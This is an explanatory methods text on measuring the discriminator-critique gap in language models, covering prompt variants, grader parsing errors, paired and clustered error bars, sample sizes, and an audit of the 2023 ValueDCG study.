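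Zhao and colleagues suggest that the examples teach stronger models the labelling rules but distract weaker ones. This fits most of the results, but Gemma-4-E4B counts as strong only by its score with examples. The examples might also have moved its threshold, as they did for Qwen3-0.6B on the logic problems. Separate hit and false-alarm rates would help show which explanation is right.

A study of the gap should use the same answers as examples in both prompts, paired with verdicts in the detection prompt and critiques in the critique prompt. Half of the answers should be sound, so the examples don't suggest that every answer is flawed. The study should also run both prompts without examples, because a model may need examples more for one task than for the other.

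A result that holds under both conditions is more convincing. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had models choose the best of their own answers and compared their choices with random picks from the same answers. The models rarely did better than chance, and this held when the team added more examples and worked-out reasoning to the prompts. Those models are old, but the check is still good.

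### Reading the replies correctly

The program that turns a written reply into a verdict can also create a gap. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used a language model to grade a small model's answers to trivia questions. Their first run produced 190 CORRECT, 0 INCORRECT, 10 RETRACTED and 0 UNCLEAR. Their program searched each grade for the string "CORRECT" first. Because "INCORRECT" contains that string, the program counted every INCORRECT grade as CORRECT.

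They noticed the fault because the program reported perfect initial accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and they had already read transcripts in which that model gave wrong answers. They fixed it by matching whole words and checking for INCORRECT first. Because they had saved the transcripts, they only had to regrade them, which took minutes.

The same fault in a gap study would make it look as if the detector flagged no answers, so the gap would look strongly negative. A search for the word "flaw" would cause the opposite error by counting "I found no flaws" as a detection.

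Searching for keywords is just as risky when scoring explanations. Aamir and Bin Adil also compared their grader with a program that looked for the correct answer anywhere in the reply. That program would accept "it's not Mars, it's Venus" when the answer was Mars. It missed many cases where a model abandoned a correct answer, understating the rate by 18 points for one model and 24 for the other. A program that looks for the name of a planted flaw could similarly credit a critique that mentions the relevant step but approves it.

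Replies without a recognisable verdict need a rule too. On the 1,200 logic problems, 113 of Qwen3-8B's replies contained neither YES nor NO. Its accuracy was 84.8% with these replies counted as errors and 93.7% with them left out. The first figure describes what a user would get, while the second is closer to what the model can detect. Critiques rarely fail because of their format, so reporting only the first figure makes the gap look smaller or more negative.

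Jiang and colleagues scored an invalid choice as if the model had picked its worst answer. Usually fewer than 5% of replies were invalid, but that can be enough to affect the results. If a random answer is right 50% of the time and the worst one 20% of the time, scoring 5% of replies as the worst answer instead of a random one lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. Many of the differences they measured were no larger than that, such as 1.1 points for Llama 3 70B on school mathematics.

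Before a full run, a researcher should:

- Test the parser on hand-written replies, including "INCORRECT", "not flawed" and a reply that changes its mind.
- Count each verdict and look for totals that can't be right, such as zero.
- Read a sample of replies that the parser couldn't classify.
- Save every reply, so that fixing the parser doesn't require running the model again.

### A minimal set of prompts

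One prompt for each ability is not enough. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two judging prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, with 20 trials each. Changing the wording affected how often the judges contradicted themselves, and on several questions it reversed the majority verdict. Repeating the same prompt won't reveal such reversals, though ten questions are too few to estimate how common they are.

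*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) offers a practical pattern. It tests every item under six conditions, made from two orders of the answers and three sets of instructions. The instructions ask for the better response, tell the judge to reject any response with a material error, or tell it to check the evidence first. A gap study needs variants for critiques as well, and five pairs of prompts cover the main problems:

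| Variant | Detection prompt | Critique prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base | "Does this answer contain a flaw?", with yes or no | "Describe the most serious flaw in this answer" |
| Different premise | "Is this answer free of flaws?", with yes or no | "Describe the most serious flaw, or reply 'none'" |
| New wording | "Flawed" or "sound" as labels, with the sound option first | The base request in other words |
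| Worked examples | Base, plus two flawed and two sound answers with verdicts | Different premise, plus the same four answers with critiques or "none" |
| Reasoning | Base, after up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning | Base, after up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning |

The new-wording variant saves time by changing several things at once. If the gap changes, the researcher can test the labels and the order separately. To measure how worked examples affect critiques, the researcher can compare the prompt that includes them with the prompt in the second row, since both allow the reply "none".

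For 1,200 answers, the five variants require 6,000 verdicts and 6,000 critiques. Human ratings cost far more than model replies, so raters could judge all five critiques for a random 200 answers and only the base critique for each of the rest. That adds 800 ratings to the 1,200 the study already needs. The researcher should choose the base prompts before seeing any test results, and fit a separate detection threshold for each variant on other questions. Any remaining change in the gap is then more likely to come from the model's judgements and critiques than from a shifted threshold.

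## Error bars, reporting and an audit of a published gap

A study that finds a gap of 15 points on 1,000 flawed answers would have found a somewhat different gap on another 1,000. To interpret the figure, a reader needs to know how much it could vary and exactly what the researchers subtracted from what.

### The paired standard error

Suppose each flawed answer scores 1 if the model detected the flaw but did not explain it, −1 if the model explained it but did not detect it, and 0 otherwise. The gap is the average of these scores. In the earlier two-by-two table, 200 answers score 1 and 50 score −1, so the gap is 150/1,000, or 15 points. With b and c for these two counts and n for the number of answers, the standard error is

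√[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²)/n].

Here it is √[(0.25 − 0.0225)/1,000], or about 1.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of 12 to 18 points.

Treating the 80% detected and the 65% explained as results from separate sets of answers would give the gap a standard error of 2.0 points. That is too large, because the model tends to detect and explain the same flaws. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired calculation for comparing two models on the same questions, and the algebra is the same for two abilities of one model. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied both calculations to 40 comparisons between models, and the unpaired one typically required about twice as many questions.

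If b and c are small, an exact test is safer. It calculates how often a fair coin would split the b + c answers at least as unevenly. Aamir and Bin Adil used this test to compare ways of pressing a model to change a correct answer. With one small model, "Are you sure?" changed the answer on 32 questions where an emotional appeal failed, and the reverse happened on 13. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 0.7% of the time, but they made six comparisons, and correcting for that raised the figure to 4%. A study that tests the gap under several prompts needs the same correction.

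The standard error of 1.5 points covers only the flawed answers. If the study compares detection and critiques at equal false-alarm rates, errors in those rates also affect the gap. Under the bell-curve assumption, the example detector's hit rate rises by about 1.6 points for each extra point of false alarms near a rate of 10%. With 1,000 sound answers, each false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 0.95 points. If the two errors are independent, they contribute a standard error of 2.1 points to the gap, which combines in quadrature with the 1.5 points to give 2.6. With only 200 sound answers, the total would be 5.0, so using fewer sound answers to save money can make the gap estimate much less precise.

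### Answers that share a passage or template

These formulas assume that the answers are independent. Five answers about the same passage usually aren't, because a passage may invite flaws that are easy to notice and hard to explain. The design effect is the factor by which this multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the average number of answers in a cluster and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how similar the scores within a cluster are. With five answers per passage and an ICC of 0.25, the design effect is 2. The standard error rises from 1.5 points to 2.1, and the 95% interval widens to between 11 and 19 points.

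The error in the gap depends on the correlation between the 1, 0 and −1 scores. A passage that makes flaws equally hard to detect and to explain adds little error to the gap, even if it greatly lowers both the detection and explanation scores.

The effect of clustering varies widely. Miller found that clustering raised the standard error of a model's score by a factor of 1.1 on one reading-comprehension test and 3.0 on another. Kotawala measured design effects for differences between models on MMLU-Pro, a large test covering 14 subjects. The median was 1.88, but one was 31.5, which raised the number of questions needed for that comparison from 432 to 13,621. That design effect was so large because each subject had about 859 questions, even though the correlation within subjects was only 0.036.

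Resampling by cluster gives an interval without a formula for each complication:

1. Put all answers that share a passage or template in one cluster. A sound answer and its damaged copy belong together, and so do all the prompt variants of one answer.
2. Draw clusters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the study.
3. Keep everything in each drawn cluster, match the false-alarm rates again and calculate the gap.
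4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

Villuri and colleagues did this for their logic problems by resampling the 30 proof structures instead of the 1,200 trials. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, not their paraphrases. The Python library *evalci* (2026) supports both paired and clustered comparisons.

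Researchers should choose the clusters before they see the results. In Kotawala's analysis of nine pairs of models, the test was too small to distinguish the models in four pairs with random clusters, in six with subjects as clusters, and in all nine with clusters of similar difficulty.

### How many answers a 5-point gap needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent flawed answers is about

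n = 7.85 × (s − δ²)/δ²,

where s is the share of answers on which detection and explanation disagree. The table gives the numbers for a 5-point gap.

| Share that disagree | Independent answers | With a design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 610 |
| 25% | 780 | 1,550 |
| 40% | 1,250 | 2,500 |

A study with the same share of disagreement as the example therefore needs about 800 flawed answers, or 1,600 if they are clustered. With 380 independent answers, an observed gap of 5 points would just reach significance, but the study would miss a true gap of that size about half the time. Showing that one model's gap is 5 points larger than another's takes about twice as many answers as detecting a 5-point gap in one model, unless the two models' scores are correlated.

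Users can get the wrong sample size from common calculators. For a difference between 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, the correct sample size is 1,028. Kotawala found that with three of five common tools, a user who multiplies the result for separate groups by one minus the correlation gets 515.

Some of the noise comes from sampling the model's critiques. A verdict based on the logit margin is fixed, but the same model may write a valid critique on one attempt and a vague one on the next. Averaging the ratings of several critiques per answer reduces this noise. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, taking ten samples per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on MATH500, noise from the choice of questions was typically less than half the noise from the models' sampled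 answers.

Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely reply, is a poor substitute for drawing extra samples per question. It can turn the sampling noise into larger differences between questions, which extra samples can't reduce.

### Error from raters and grading models

Rater leniency biases the gap because it raises only the critique score. In a comparison of two models' critiques, leniency would raise both scores and mostly cancel out.

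Suppose raters' acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, and four raters each judge a quarter of the critiques. Their average leniency then has a standard error of 3 points. Combining this with the 2.1 points from clustered answers gives a total standard error of 3.7 points, which adding answers cannot reduce below 3. With 16 raters, the raters' contribution falls to 1.5 points and the total to 2.6. Spreading the same number of ratings over more people improves precision at little extra cost.

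*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used real ratings to simulate comparisons between two models. On 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people, a comparison with 5,000 ratings had a p-value of 0.019 without accounting for each person rating many items, and 0.045 after accounting for it. On social media comments rated in batches, accounting for it raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. This adjustment requires resampling raters as well as answers, so a study has to record who rated each critique.

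Replacing human raters with one grading model removes the variation between raters but not the error, because every score then depends on that model's leniency. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge the safety of 141 responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. In this application and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

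Correcting for a grader's mistakes adds error too. The earlier correction from 60% to 68% relied on 44 correct critiques, so it alone has a standard error of 3.7 points, more than the remaining two-point gap. Reducing that error to one point would take about 590 human-labelled correct critiques. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives intervals that account for uncertainty from both the test answers and the human-labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one correction for several models needs justification, because even a small remaining bias can reverse the result of a close comparison.

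In the example, the clustered flawed answers contribute a standard error of 2.1 points, the sound answers, with the same design effect, contribute 3.0, and the 16 raters contribute 1.5. Combined in quadrature, these give a standard error of 4.0 points, so the 95% interval for the 15-point gap is about 7 to 23, much wider than the original 12 to 18.

### What to report

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited 628 AI papers and found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. A report of a gap needs this information and several other details. The last column shows how the example study might report them.

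| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and scale | What is subtracted from what | Detection minus critique, in points of hit rate |
| Answers | Who wrote them, and how many are flawed and sound | 1,000 of each from another model, on 200 passages |
| Flaws | Whether they are planted or natural, and who checked them | Planted by a model, all checked by a person |
| Discriminator | The reading and the threshold | Logit margin, with the threshold set to match the critiques' false alarms |
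| Critique measure | Who judges, and what a critique must state | 16 people; it must name the planted flaw and say why it is wrong |
| False-alarm rates | Both rates | 10% for each |
| Effort | Training, samples and reasoning on each side | No training, one verdict and one critique, no reasoning |
| Prompt variants | How many the team tried, and the gap for each | Five pairs, with gaps of 9 to 17 points |
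| Error | The interval and what it covers | 7 to 23 points, covering passages and raters |

A report should also give the two scores separately, because the gap can't show which of them differs between models. In *MMPCBench*, all five models noted a defect at similar rates while reasoning, with a standard deviation of 8% of the average. The rates at which they noted it in their final responses varied more, with a standard deviation of 38% of the average. Li and colleagues could therefore attribute the differences between models mainly to what the models left out of their responses.

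### An audit of the value-understanding study

In *Measuring Value Understanding in Language Models through Discriminator-Critique Gap*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) used the name of the 2022 gap for a very different measurement. This paper is the original version of *ValueDCG* and has a different scoring procedure. It covers ten values, including power, benevolence and hedonism, from the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychological questionnaire. The dataset has 100 open-ended questions, each with ten baseline answers, each expressing one value. Every answer comes with a reason why it fits its value.

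The model under test first answers a question. It then receives the ten baseline answers, without the names of the values, and picks the one closest in values to its own answer. GPT-4 rates from 0 to 1 how similar the two answers' values are, which gives the "know what" score. Next, the model explains why the baseline answer matches. GPT-4 compares this explanation with the reason in the dataset, on the same scale, to give the "know why" score. The gap is the absolute difference between the two scores, averaged over the questions.

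Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Vicuna-33B and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. "Know what" scores rose with model size and "know why" scores were high throughout, so the gap shrank. The models were better at "know why" than "know what". Zhang and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that models may invent plausible reasons without understanding the values.

These results are now history, and even for 2023 they are weak evidence about size. Only the two Llama models are versions of one model that differ mainly in size, so differences in training could explain much of the trend. Applying the reporting list gives a mixed picture:

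| Item | In the 2023 study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and scale | Absolute difference between two similarity scores | Clear, but loses the direction |
| Answers and flaws | The model's own answers, with no known flaws | Clear, but there is no flaw to detect |
| Discriminator | A choice among ten baseline answers, rated by GPT-4 | Clear, but depends on the model's first answer |
| Critique measure | Similarity to a reason written with GPT-4 | Human agreement described as high, without figures |
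| False-alarm rates | None | Open |
| Effort | No extra training, one choice and one explanation | Roughly equal |
| Prompt variants | No value prompt, or a prompt about one of ten values | Varies the context, but not the wording of the tasks |
| Error | No intervals | Open |

The study does plot the two scores separately, so a reader can see the direction of the average difference. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because taking the absolute value for each question counts noise as part of the gap. In the two-by-two example, the average absolute difference would be 25 points instead of 15, because the 200 and the 50 would add up instead of partly cancelling. If a model's two scores were equal apart from independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the reported gap would be about 0.11, and adding questions wouldn't reduce it. The reported gap could therefore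 shrink with model size just because larger models' scores are less noisy.

The "know what" score also measures more than recognition. If a model's answer mixes several values, none of the ten baseline answers will match it well, and even the best choice will get a low score. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap was usually smaller when they first prompted the model with a value, but the prompt also changed the answers. For Llama 2 7B, a prompt about benevolence raised the answers' average similarity to the benevolence baselines from 0.54 to 0.66. The measure is crude, but the increase suggests that part of the smaller gap came from answers that were easier to match. A better test of recognition would check whether the model picked the baseline answer that an independent grader rates closest.

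GPT-4 helped write the questions, baseline answers and reasons. It also graded the results and was one of the models tested, so its explanations may score well because they resemble its own earlier writing.

Explanations that only sound right may also get a high "know why" score. In an example from the grading prompts, the baseline answer describes a student who resists a professor's outdated research method and wins acclaim for a better one. The reference reason attributes this to achievement, but the explanation being graded emphasises personal freedom. GPT-4 has to compare how reasonable the two are, so the explanation could score well despite pointing to a different value.

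This makes the 2023 gap a different quantity from the 2022 one. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues measured both abilities by the quality of the answers they were used to select, had a person or program check each critique, and kept the sign of the gap. Both studies found cases where explanation scored higher than detection, but probably for opposite reasons. In 2022, explanation probably scored higher because the checker discarded wrong critiques. In 2023, no one checked whether the match the model chose and then explained was right, so a convincing explanation of a wrong match could raise the score. The shrinking gap in the 2023 study is therefore not evidence that larger models are better at explaining the flaws they detect.

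A closer equivalent would show the model answers that are each labelled with a value, with some of the labels wrong. For example, a story about fighting for free speech might be labelled "hedonism". The model would detect the flaw by rejecting the label, and its critique would have to explain why the label doesn't fit. The correctly labelled answers would be used to measure false-alarm rates. A grader who knows which labels are wrong could then apply rules like those in *Tampered ML*, which don't allow graders to piece together a match from unrelated remarks.
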